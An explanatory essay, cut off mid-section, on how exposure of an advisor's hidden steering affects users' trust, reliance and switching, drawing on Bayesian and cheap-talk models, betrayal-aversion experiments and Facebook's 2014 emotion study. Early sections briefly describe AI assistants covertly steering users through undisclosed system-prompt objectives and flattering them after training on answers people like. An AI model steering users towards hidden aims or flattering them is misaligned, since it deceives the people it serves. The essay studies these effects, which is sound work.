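# How the exposure of hidden steering changes trust in an advisor and reliance on it

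## What counts as hidden steering, and how do trust, reliance and switching differ?

Hidden steering is influence on a person's choices, beliefs or feelings towards an aim that the advisor does not disclose. It works through people's existing trust in the advisor. A trusted advisor is a person, service or system whose selection, ranking or advice people follow without checking most of it. Many adults use several every day, such as a search engine, a social media feed, a shopping tool, perhaps a financial advisor, and increasingly an AI assistant. Checking their advice is rarely practical. For example, someone who asks for a good dishwasher sees the three models on the list, but not the forty that were left out, and does not know whether the advisor earns a commission on the first.

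An exposure is an event through which users learn of the steering, such as a leak, a published study, an investigation or the advisor's own admission. What users then believe about the advisor is separate from what they do about it, but people often treat evidence about one as if it settled the other.

### Steering, open persuasion, error and data misuse

A shopping assistant is doing hidden steering if it puts an expensive kettle at the top of its results because the maker pays a commission, without disclosing the payment. A salesperson in the maker's own shop who praises the same kettle is using open persuasion, because the customer knows who pays the salesperson and can discount the praise. If an out-of-date product list leads the assistant to recommend a kettle that the maker recalled last month, the advice is an error. It may do more damage than the paid recommendation, but it serves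 nobody's aim. A company that sells customers' search histories to an insurer has misused their data, even if all its recommendations were sound.

In real cases, a single exposure may reveal both data misuse and hidden steering, because misused data can help someone aim the steering. Users who are furious about their data may not have thought about the ranking at all. Customers also can't tell the out-of-date list from the paid ranking by the result, since both lead them to a poor kettle. Only information about the aim behind the recommendation distinguishes the two, so a bad recommendation alone doesn't expose hidden steering.

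Philosophers have mostly discussed this subject as manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion offers reasons to weigh and coercion takes options away, but both happen openly. On this account, people who later discover they were manipulated "feel played" because they realise they misunderstood their own motives when they chose. Hidden steering is a wider category. The paid ranking counts even if it relies only on customers' habit of starting at the top. The aim doesn't have to be commercial, since Facebook altered users' feeds in its emotion experiment to study their moods. It doesn't have to be bad either. Susser and colleagues think that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative,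 but that the benefit may justify it.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that manipulation is often open. In one of his cases, a father talks his daughter out of a trip to New York by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she can see exactly what he is doing. Klenk concludes that carelessness, not concealment, makes influence manipulative. He may well be right about what the word means, but his objection matters less for the study of exposure, because the father has nothing hidden to expose.

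The definition is hard to apply to AI assistants for a different reason. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, describe AI manipulation as a system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. The objective may be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. But it may also arise without anyone choosing it, as when training that rewards answers people like produces a model that flatters them. Whether that is steering or error seems to depend on what the developer knew and didn't disclose, which outsiders can seldom establish.

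Some developers publish a behaviour specification, a document that states how they intend their AI models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model can depart from its specification. A specification is also more general than intent disclosure, which means telling users what an advisor is trying to make them do or believe. For example, "This chatbot will argue for the new tax" discloses intent, whereas the label "AI-generated" only tells users what the advisor is.

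### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the advisor is competent, honest and acting in the user's interest. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is the source of these three parts, which it calls ability, integrity and benevolence. It treats them as grounds for trust and defines trust itself as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone. The parts can vary independently, so an exposure can damage some more than others. News that a search engine favours its parent company's services damages belief in its benevolence, and in its integrity if the company had promised neutral results, but has little effect on belief in its ability to find a pharmacy open on Sunday.

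Reliance is how often a user consults the advisor and how far they follow its advice. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that has strongly influenced later AI research, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argues that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Mayer and colleagues had already observed that people cooperate with those they distrust when they lack alternatives. Greater trust also does not always bring greater reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues' *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI (systems built so that people can follow their reasoning), cites an experiment in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

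High trust doesn't always come with high reliance, or low trust with low reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study using interviews and think-aloud sessions, found that students relied heavily on AI answers despite trusting them little, which they attributed to invented facts and weak mathematics. The same students trusted human experts more but relied on them less, apparently because experts were socially harder to approach. Interviews show what people report about their habits, so the finding is better evidence that trust and reliance can differ than of how much they differ.

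### From exposure to switching

Several steps separate an exposure from the loss of a user. The user has to hear of the exposure, believe it, see it as steering, trust the advisor less and rely on it less, and may then switch. Switching means moving some or all use to another advisor, or to none. The middle steps come from Lee and See, who borrow a sequence from social psychology that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour.

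Exposing hidden steering doesn't always lower trust. Many users never hear of a leak, even one that the technology press covers for a week. Others hear of it but believe the company's denial. Some accept the facts but see the steering as a mistake or as ordinary business. A user who always assumed that the results were for sale has no trust in them to lose. Trust can also fall for only some of an advisor's functions, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For example, someone might stop believing an assistant's product recommendations but still ask it to proofread letters.

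The later links are weaker still. Lee and See point out that people may lack the time to act on an attitude, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognised manipulation without changing their behaviour, and some in which people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites work finding that people scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so it may also matter whether the advice was welcome.

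The switching cost is whatever a user loses by changing advisors, such as contacts, history, habit or time. Switching also requires an alternative. Spillover is a loss of trust in advisors who had no part in the exposed conduct. Strong spillover can keep users with the exposed advisor, since someone who has concluded that all feeds are rigged has little reason to change feeds.

An invented example shows how the number of people affected shrinks at each step. Of 1,000 users, half hear of the exposure and four-fifths of those believe it, which leaves 400. If half of them regard it as steering, and three-quarters of that group lower their trust, 150 people now trust the advisor less. If a third of these use it less, and a fifth of those who use it less leave, the service loses 10 customers. A pollster who asked all the users would find that 15% trusted the advisor less, while the company would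 find that 1% had closed their accounts.

The way a survey asks about trust also affects its results. If it explains the affair first, every respondent has heard about it, which is the first link, and the same invented rates would give 300 people trusting less instead of 150. Experiments do something similar at the debriefing, when researchers reveal what they had hidden from participants. Everyone who reacts at that stage has heard the news, and from a source with little reason to lie.

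"Backlash" can refer to a loss of trust, of reliance or of users, or to a public protest, and an exposure may produce any one of these without the others. People also leave an advisor because their friends did or because a rival became cheaper, so a fall in use after an exposure wasn't necessarily caused by it.

### What the measures record

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. The most common one in studies of AI has twelve statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Many researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all twelve into one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested that practice on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers acceptably, but a single scale fitted them badly.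 This could matter a good deal after hidden steering is exposed, because a user may become wary of an assistant while thinking it as capable as before, and a single average does not separate the two. Many studies instead use a single question of their own, which makes their results harder to compare.

Researchers also measure intention, which some papers report as reliance. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-mediated financial advice, notes that its reliance measure records what participants said they would do and that it did not observe their financial behaviour. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* reports a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, in which a medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour (0.36 standard deviations). Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and then do not. If a third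 of users tell a poll that they will delete an app, the result is therefore better read as a measure of anger, or perhaps as a loose upper limit on departures, than as a forecast.

Laboratory studies can observe reliance directly. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people drop their first answer and adopt the advisor's. Where answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

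weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses 100, receives the advice 150 and settles on 120, they have moved 20 of the 50 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this is the only common measure that extends to answers on a continuous scale.

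The measured weight people give to advice depends on how it is calculated. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised numerical forecasts after seeing advice. Averaged person by person, the weight was 0.38 for a company's AI system and 0.41 for a personal one. A regression over all rounds together, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first guess, produced weights of 0.65 for the company's system and 0.55 for the personal one. The regression's confidence intervals overlap widely, so neither ranking is very reliable. The averages also excluded rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first guess, and limited each round's weight to between 0 and 1, so a person who moved away from the advice was recorded as having ignored it.

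Less reliance does not always mean better judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people accept an AI system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Weight of advice alone cannot show whether a user has started rejecting only the steered recommendations or the sound ones as well.

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence consists of companies' own counts. An active user is normally anyone who opened the service at least once in the day or month, so a person who drops from forty visits a month to two still counts as a monthly active user. New users can also replace those who leave without changing the total. Uninstalling an app is a more deliberate act, but people can delete an app and keep using the website, or stop using the app without deleting it. Money withdrawn from an adviser is better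 evidence, because moving it usually costs the client something. But clients also withdraw money to pay taxes or to escape a falling market, and a few large accounts can dominate the sum. None of these counts shows why people left or withdrew money. Comparison with similar services over the same weeks helps, unless the exposure affected those services too.

### Recognising a tactic and resisting a threat

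Two psychological theories address how users react once they know about the steering. Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed the first, for advertising and selling, in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. In this model, people learn over time what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and recognising a tactic changes how they interpret a message. When the person selling a coat compliments a customer on it, the customer interprets the compliment differently than if a stranger had given it, and revises their opinion of both the seller and the coat. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the field with demonstrating many such effects but think it still needs better theory to explain them.

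The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea of reactance in 1966. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes it as a state that motivates people to restore a freedom they believe they have when something threatens or removes it. Reactance grows with the intensity of the threat and the importance of the freedom, according to *New Directions in Reactance Research*. Users perceive no threat while steering stays hidden, so under this theory they should start to resist only after it is exposed.

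The two theories suggest different behaviour. A user who has recognised a tactic has reason to discount advice affected by the hidden aim and keep accepting the rest. A user experiencing reactance may reject good advice along with bad, or do the opposite of what the advisor recommends, which a weight of advice cut off at zero would miss. Questionnaires don't distinguish these responses well. For example, the scale for perceived threats to freedom in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* includes the statement "The message tried to manipulate me", which a user who has calmly recognised a tactic could also agree with.

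Anger is probably the more telling sign, since researchers commonly measure reactance as anger plus negative thoughts. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats, unexplained changes of setting drew more anger than explained ones, but the averages were close (1.77 against 1.49). In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a campaign's chatbot and showed some of them its persuasive instructions beforehand. These participants were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them than people who saw only an AI label (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale), and the chatbot moved their opinions about half as far. Their anger did not rise measurably and stayed near the bottom of the scale. These results favour recognition over reactance. But the participants learned of the aim before the chatbot had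 influenced them, and people who find out afterwards may well be angrier.

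## How much should a revelation change a reasonable user's reliance?

After an exposure, users may overreact in anger and leave an advisor that is still the best one available, or they may stay calm and keep relying on one that is cheating them. Judging their reactions requires a benchmark for how far a reasonable user would change course, which a small model can provide. In this model, the user first revises the probability that the advisor is biased, meaning that it steers users towards an undisclosed aim, and then compares the value of staying with the value of leaving.

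### Updating and switching

The first step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

probability of bias after the exposure = (p × b) ÷ (p × b + (1 − p) × h)

Here p is the user's prior probability that the advisor is biased, b is the chance of an exposure if the advisor is biased, and h is the chance of one if the advisor is honest. The value of h isn't zero, because journalists make mistakes and a leaked document can make an innocent practice look bad.

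Suppose that p is 10%, b is 0.5 and h is 0.02. Out of 1,000 advisors, 100 are biased, and 50 of those are exposed. The other 900 are honest, but 18 of them are exposed too. So 50 of the 68 exposed advisors are biased, and after an exposure the user's estimate of the probability that the advisor is biased should rise from 10% to about 74%.

The second step is a comparison:

leave if N × (R − S) > C

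A user should switch to a rival advisor only if the expected gain per period, multiplied by the number of periods of future use, exceeds the switching cost. Suppose that honest advice is worth 10 per period, biased advice 7 and the rival's advice 9. If the user initially sees a 10% chance that the current advisor is biased, staying is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7 per period, which is more than the rival offers. If the exposure raises that chance to about 73%, staying is worth about 7.8. The rival is then better by about 1.2 per period, or 12 over ten periods, so the user should leave only if switching costs less than about 12.

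Even a user who is certain of the bias would gain only 2 per period by leaving, or 20 over ten periods. A user who would lose contacts and history worth 25 by leaving should therefore stay with an advisor they know to be biased. So continued use after a scandal doesn't show that users disbelieved the news or didn't mind it.

The result also depends heavily on the rival. If the scandal lowers the rival's expected value from 9 to 8, the threshold falls from about 12 to about 2, and almost every user should stay with the exposed advisor, even though their opinion of it hasn't improved. Researchers measured this kind of spillover after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. A one-point drop is large, though. If bias would also reduce the rival's value by 3 per period, the user has to consider bias 33 percentage points more likely at a company the exposure didn't mention. That may be reasonable if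 both companies make money the same way, but it is harder to justify otherwise.

Users are least likely to know h, the probability that an honest advisor faces a damaging story. If h is 0.1 instead of 0.02, the same exposure raises the probability of bias only to 36%. Staying is then worth 8.9, and the user should leave only if switching is almost free. Two sensible people can therefore act differently on the same report if one of them thinks the press often accuses honest companies.

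A cynic who already put the chance of bias at 50% would raise it to 96%. The cynic's value of staying would fall by 1.4, from 8.5 to 7.1, compared with 1.9 for the trusting user. But the cynic now has more reason to leave, since the threshold is about 19 instead of 12. A survey that measured only the change in trust would rank these two users in the wrong order.

In the model so far, the user can only stay as before or leave. In practice, users can also learn from an exposure where to be careful. If someone who learns about a commission starts skipping the first result, biased advice might be worth 8.5 to them instead of 7, which would lower the threshold from 12 to about 1. The model also assumes that a biased advisor stays biased. If users believed a published promise to stop, the value of staying would rise.

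### Why an advisor can mislead people and keep them

In the model, bias simply subtracts 3 from the value of advice. Economists have worked out in more detail what a biased advisor would choose to say and how much of it listeners should believe.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modeled a better-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Their interests differ, and the receiver knows by how much. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own approach, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and, in effect, reports only the range that contains the truth.

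In a textbook case, a customer is buying a kettle, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The shop's advisor knows the right amount but wants the customer to spend 10 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what the customer spends and what that side wants. Exact advice cannot work, because the advisor would add 10, the customer would learn to subtract 10, and the advisor would then add 20. But the advisor can credibly say whether the right amount is below or above 30. A customer who hears "below" spends 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" spends 65. If the right amount is exactly 30, the advisor wants the customer to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The advisor therefore prefers 15 when the right amount is below 30 and 65 when it is above, and so has no reason to lie.

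With a bias of 5 instead of 10, the advisor can credibly distinguish three ranges, and with a bias of 1 it can distinguish seven. At 25 or more, the advice carries no information. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' preferences are, provided they settle on the most detailed equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right, and they published a corrected proof.

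In this model, the user knows the advisor's bias from the start, so it describes advice after an exposure better than advice before one. It suggests that a reasonable user would keep listening but rely on the advice for coarser questions. The model also always has an equilibrium in which the user ignores all advice and the advisor therefore has no reason to offer anything useful. But before the advisor learns the facts of a particular case, both sides can expect to do better in the equilibrium with the most detailed advice. Users who respond to a scandal by ignoring an advisor completely may therefore be giving up useful advice they could still have had.

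*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, when only conduct can show reliability. An advisor who gives accurate and valuable information for long enough becomes credible. This gives an advisor with bad motives a reason to behave like a friend, since good recommendations now create the chance to profit from a bad one later. Sobel also describes when exploiting that trust is profitable. Suppose an advisor earns 1 per period from a trusting customer and could earn 6 from a single piece of bad advice that ends the relationship. Honesty earns more if ten periods remain, but the bad advice earns more if only four do.

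Sobel's argument weakens the evidence users most naturally turn to after an exposure, the advisor's history of treating them well. If a biased advisor would have behaved just as well, a good record is equally likely from a biased or an unbiased advisor and shouldn't change the user's estimate of the probability of bias. The record does show that the advisor is competent. A user who reasons "it has never let me down" is partly treating evidence of ability as evidence of benevolence.

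Real advisors make honest mistakes, so an error doesn't prove that they lied, as it would for an advisor known to be perfectly informed. This makes lying less risky for them. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisors with noisy private information, such as financial insiders and market gurus. The noise makes it hard for the public to learn whether announcements are honest, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Benabou and Laroque concluded that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify.

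An invented example shows how well noise can hide bias. Suppose an honest forecaster is right 80% of the time. A biased one gives the same forecasts but reverses one in ten, so it is right 74% of the time. A wrong forecast is then only 1.3 times as likely from the biased forecaster as from the honest one. A user who starts with a 10% estimate that the forecaster is biased should raise it to about 13% after one wrong forecast, or lower it to about 9% after one correct forecast. A biased forecaster would typically have to make around 200 forecasts before its record brought this user's estimate to 50%. If honest forecasters were always right, a single error would be enough to show that a forecaster was biased.

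With a record that long, the public would eventually recognize a dishonest forecaster who never changed. But the steering can continue indefinitely if the public also thinks a dishonest forecaster may since have become honest, because old errors then count for less.

In the earlier example, an exposure was 25 times as likely for a biased advisor as for an honest one. For the user of these forecasts, that is about as much evidence of bias as twelve wrong forecasts in a row. It can therefore be rational for users to change their minds overnight after a leak, even if years of mediocre recommendations had not changed them.

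A user also has less reason to leave an advisor who steers only occasionally. If advice is worth 10 per period without steering and 7 with it, an advisor who steers in one period out of ten gives advice worth 9.7 on average, which is still better than a rival's 9. A user who knows these figures for certain should stay, even if switching takes no effort.

### Betrayal aversion

People often don't weigh betrayal this coolly. Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in *Betrayal aversion*, asked participants to choose between two equally priced cars with different airbags. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them as it opened. More than two-thirds chose the first car, accepting nearly double the risk of death to avoid a tiny risk of being killed by their own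 safety device. People who chose between plain risks of 2% and 1.01% took the smaller one, so the arithmetic hadn't confused them. Experiments with vaccines and smoke alarms found similar results.

The choice is a mistake if all that matters is staying alive. Koehler and Gershoff argue that it may still be reasonable, because a betrayal does harm beyond the immediate injury. A security guard who robs the shop also makes it harder for the owner to trust other guards, and they argue that an airbag that kills a driver can similarly cause mistrust of manufacturers and safety agencies. Their argument seems stronger for a company that steers its users than for an airbag, because steering is evidence about the company's intentions and an airbag has none.

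Emotion explains at least part of the effect. Koehler and Gershoff (*Safety First?*, 2011) found in five studies that people chose the safer product more often when something dampened their feelings about the betrayal, such as positive imagery, a picture of the risks, or choosing for someone else.

Economists have looked for the same aversion in games played for money. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) asked people how likely a good outcome had to be before they would take a risk. Another person decided the outcome in one version and chance decided it in the others, with the same payoffs. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011), participants demanded a 54% chance of a good outcome before they would trust a person, but only 37% before they would take a gamble. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found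 the same tendency in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning point out that a 2007 study only partly replicated the finding, and their title names a rival motive, a principled willingness to trust. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) later questioned whether fear of betrayal guides trust in strangers at all. Ordinary loss aversion might also account for some of the gap between trusting a person and taking a gamble.

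Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, designed an experiment to meet that last objection. They held the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether investors could find out that their partner had betrayed them. Investment was about a third lower when they could find out. This is the most relevant result for exposures because it separates the harm of being cheated from the harm of learning about it. If learning of a betrayal hurts in itself, information can harm the user, which the model above rules out. Some users may then prefer not to read the leaked documents, and those who do read them would have a reason to leave that is unrelated to the quality of future advice.

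The model can include betrayal aversion as an extra loss. If dealing with a biased advisor feels as bad to the user as losing another 1 per period, the threshold for leaving rises from about 12 to about 19. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the feeling itself makes the user worse off or only distorts their estimate of what the advice is worth, which the experiments don't settle. The user may also fear that the rival is biased, so betrayal aversion can push them towards having no advisor at all.

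It is less clear how common the aversion is outside the laboratory. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), a pre-registered study of 888 US residents, found it in more than a third of participants, with vaccine acceptance falling by 8 to 26%. Participants were responding to described situations, so the gap between intentions and behaviour applies here too. The aversion is also not necessarily bad for groups. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) found more reciprocity and more profitable exchange in groups that included betrayal-averse members. A user who leaves an advisor in anger may end up worse off but give other advisors a reason to behave well.

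### Trust after a lie

Betrayal aversion is mostly about whether people take a risk in the first place. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied what happens afterwards. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with what they believed was one partner. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants saw the partner's decision in every round, even when they had kept their money.

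The researchers varied only the messages. Half the participants received false assurances before the first two rounds, such as a note promising to return $12. Before the third round, each participant received a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, both or neither.

Among participants who received neither, the lie made no difference in round three, when trust was low in both groups. A difference emerged as trust recovered, and by round six participants who had heard the lie were 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money than those who had suffered the same losses without a lie. A survey taken straight after the bad rounds would not have detected this difference.

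Schweitzer and colleagues observed that deception made trust recover much more slowly over four rounds of good behaviour. Their conclusion that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers" is stronger than their evidence, because the long-term gap of 37 points is extrapolated from a curve fitted to a few rounds and has a standard error of 17 points.

A promise raised passing in round three by 58 points when there had been no lie, but by only about 7 points after one. In the long run the promise made no measurable difference, because consistent good behaviour had the same effect. The apology had no significant effect, though it was short and offered neither an explanation nor compensation.

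The result may be consistent with Bayes' rule. A partner who returns nothing might be greedy, careless or confused about the game, but one who first promises $12 and then returns nothing has revealed an intention, so the same loss is stronger evidence of bad character. The victim also has reason, by Sobel's argument, to doubt the good rounds that follow, because a liar who wants another chance would behave well too.

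Trust and reliance tracked each other closely in this experiment. Only 24 of the 262 participants ever reported more trust in a round when they kept the money than in a round when they passed it. The students, by contrast, relied on AI answers they didn't trust. The difficulty of switching probably explains much of the difference. Participants could always keep the $6 at no cost, whereas people who distrust a search engine still have to look things up.

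The payoffs also show why an advisor might be tempted to lie. With no message before round three, a lying partner would have earned an average of $12.92 in each of the first two rounds, compared with $8.30 for one who sent no messages. In each of the next four rounds, the liar would have averaged $3.31, compared with $5.20. Over all six rounds, the liar is still slightly ahead, at about $39 to $37. Lying loses money only if the relationship lasts longer, which is Sobel's point about when it is profitable to exploit trust.

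The advisor's response to an exposure may also matter. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks showed people a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologies produced more trust than denials when the accusation was incompetence, but denials worked better when it was a breach of integrity. A possible reason is that, in the model, an apology for steering raises the probability of bias from 74% to 100%, while an apology for a mistake offers users an innocent explanation. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe steering as an error, which gives users reason to discount that description.

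Some deceptions damage trust less than others. *Prosocial Lies* (2014) reports four studies in which deception could increase trust. Altruistic lies made people more willing to pass money in a trust game, whether they had experienced the lie themselves or only watched it. The game measures belief in the liar's benevolence, and people may still doubt the liar's word. But the finding suggests that users will judge steering partly by whom it served, and that an assistant secretly nudging people towards sleep would lose less trust than one nudging them towards a sponsor.

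Most real exposures differ from both sets of experiments in ways that could make the loss of trust smaller or larger. Hidden steering often involves no false statement, only silence about an aim, which may damage trust less than a broken promise. But Schweitzer and colleagues studied anonymous strangers, and they cite a theory that violations in established relationships have more severe consequences. Their participants also saw every fair decision the partner made after the lie. A user who has switched to another advisor sees none of the old one's later conduct, and so has little reason to revise a low opinion of it even if the steering has stopped.

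## What happened to Facebook after its emotion experiment and the Cambridge Analytica reports?

In June 2014, Facebook users learned that the company had altered some people's feeds to see whether their moods would change. In March 2018, they learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of them. After each exposure, many people told pollsters that they trusted Facebook less, but its number of daily users kept rising. That number doesn't measure how much each person does on the site, and there are some signs that people were doing less there after the second exposure.

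### The experiment

Facebook's News Feed is the list of friends' posts that users see when they open the site. Friends post more than most people could read, so an algorithm picks which posts to show. For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock interfered with that selection for 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. They published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Kramer worked at Facebook and Hancock at Cornell University.

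Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user's ID number. A second group lost negative posts in the same way, and two control groups lost posts at random. Facebook didn't add negative posts to anyone's feed, and users could still see the missing posts on their friends' pages.

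The researchers then counted emotional words in what the participants themselves wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. Kramer and colleagues argued that the effects still mattered at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

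The experiment had a clearer effect on how much people wrote. People shown fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words. That would interest any company that sells advertising, and the paper describes the study as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Counts of emotional words are only a rough guide to mood, since people may write less cheerfully to match their friends without feeling any worse.

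### What angered people

Participants could learn of the experiment only from the news, almost two and a half years later, and had no way to find out whether Facebook had altered their own feeds. According to the paper, they had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell's ethics board did not review the study as Cornell research, reasoning that Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the US rules on human research. But he was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting participants opt out.

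Commenters objected to more than the lack of consent. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analysed 2,790 reader comments on 20 British and American news articles about the study. Some commenters were upset to learn that Facebook ran experiments at all. They compared themselves to lab rats and rarely mentioned any possible benefit of the research. Others objected to manipulation, and many of these apparently hadn't known that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. They had thought the feed was a neutral record of what their friends were saying, so they were reacting to the ordinary feed as much as to the week of changes. Researchers have also studied how users react to learning this by showing them what their feeds leave out.

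People were angrier because the experiment manipulated emotions. Commenters worried that suicidal users might have seen a sadder feed, and that a company could sway elections by changing moods. Hallinan and colleagues point out that these fears went far beyond the tiny effects reported in the paper. But the commenters were judging what Facebook might do with the power to change moods, and a small effect in a crude one-week test doesn't firmly limit what it could do.

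Many other commenters weren't surprised. Some thought that anyone who trusted Facebook was a fool, and many of these said they didn't use it. Others saw nothing wrong. In the Bayesian model's terms, both groups already put the probability of steering so high that the news could hardly raise it. Although the analysis is good evidence of the reasons people had, it is poor evidence of how common each reason was, because comment sections attract people with strong views.

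### The defence that such tests are routine

The commenters who saw nothing wrong often pointed to A/B testing, the routine practice among software companies of showing different users different versions of a product and comparing the results. *Short Cuts*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a Financial Times article that blamed much of the outcry on ignorance of how heavily Facebook curates the feed every day. The column itself concluded from this daily curation that anyone appalled by the experiment should be appalled by Facebook as a whole.

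Facebook's tests were routine. Naked Capitalism's *Facebook Users Regularly Treated Like Guinea Pigs* (2014) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's data scientists had run more than 1,000 tests since 2007. A former data scientist there said that there was no real review process and that anyone on the team could run a test. The researchers didn't expect trouble because such tests were common inside the company, but the comments suggest that users didn't know about them, so the steering was still hidden.

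A better defence is that Facebook could have given everyone a feed with fewer negative posts without testing it first, and few people would have known or complained. It seems odd to object more when a company gives that feed to only some users and compares them with the rest, since the comparison at least shows whether the change does harm.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, listed in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* among the scholars who responded to the Facebook study in 2014, later investigated this reaction. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran sixteen studies with almost 6,000 people. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist can print it on their badges or on a wall poster. Participants mostly accepted either policy for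 all patients but were less willing to accept an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other. Perhaps people expect those in charge to already know which policy works, so a test looks like an admission of ignorance.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that the averages could produce this pattern even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose half the participants rate the badge 5 and the poster 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 4. If everyone judges the experiment by the option they like less, because some patients will get it, the experiment averages 3. In *Critical Condition*, their own work on corporate experiments, they found that people disliked an experiment no more than its worst condition. In response, Meyer's team asked the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. A substantial share rated the experiment below even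 the policy they liked less. Probably some people judge an experiment by its worse option and others dislike the experiment itself, and the dispute is now mainly about how often each happens.

Both explanations fit part of the reaction to Facebook. The commenters who objected to any experiment fit Meyer's account. But Hallinan and colleagues also cite a survey from shortly after the news in which people were more willing to accept a version of the study that only made feeds more positive. Those respondents seem to have judged the experiment by its worst condition. The defence is also weakest for that condition, because Facebook had no reason to think that hiding friends' good news would help the users who lost it, whereas a badge and a poster are both attempts to help patients. The researchers did have a question that mattered to users, which was whether other people's happy posts make them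 miserable, but they didn't ask for volunteers to help answer it.

Facebook apologised for how it had handled the study and said it would go on running similar ones. It later set up an internal review process for research.

### Lost trust and daily users in 2014

Bower joked in *Main result of Facebook emotion study* that the study's main result was less trust in Facebook. A Guardian reader poll seemed to support him. Hallinan and colleagues report that 84% of respondents said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% said they were considering closing their account.

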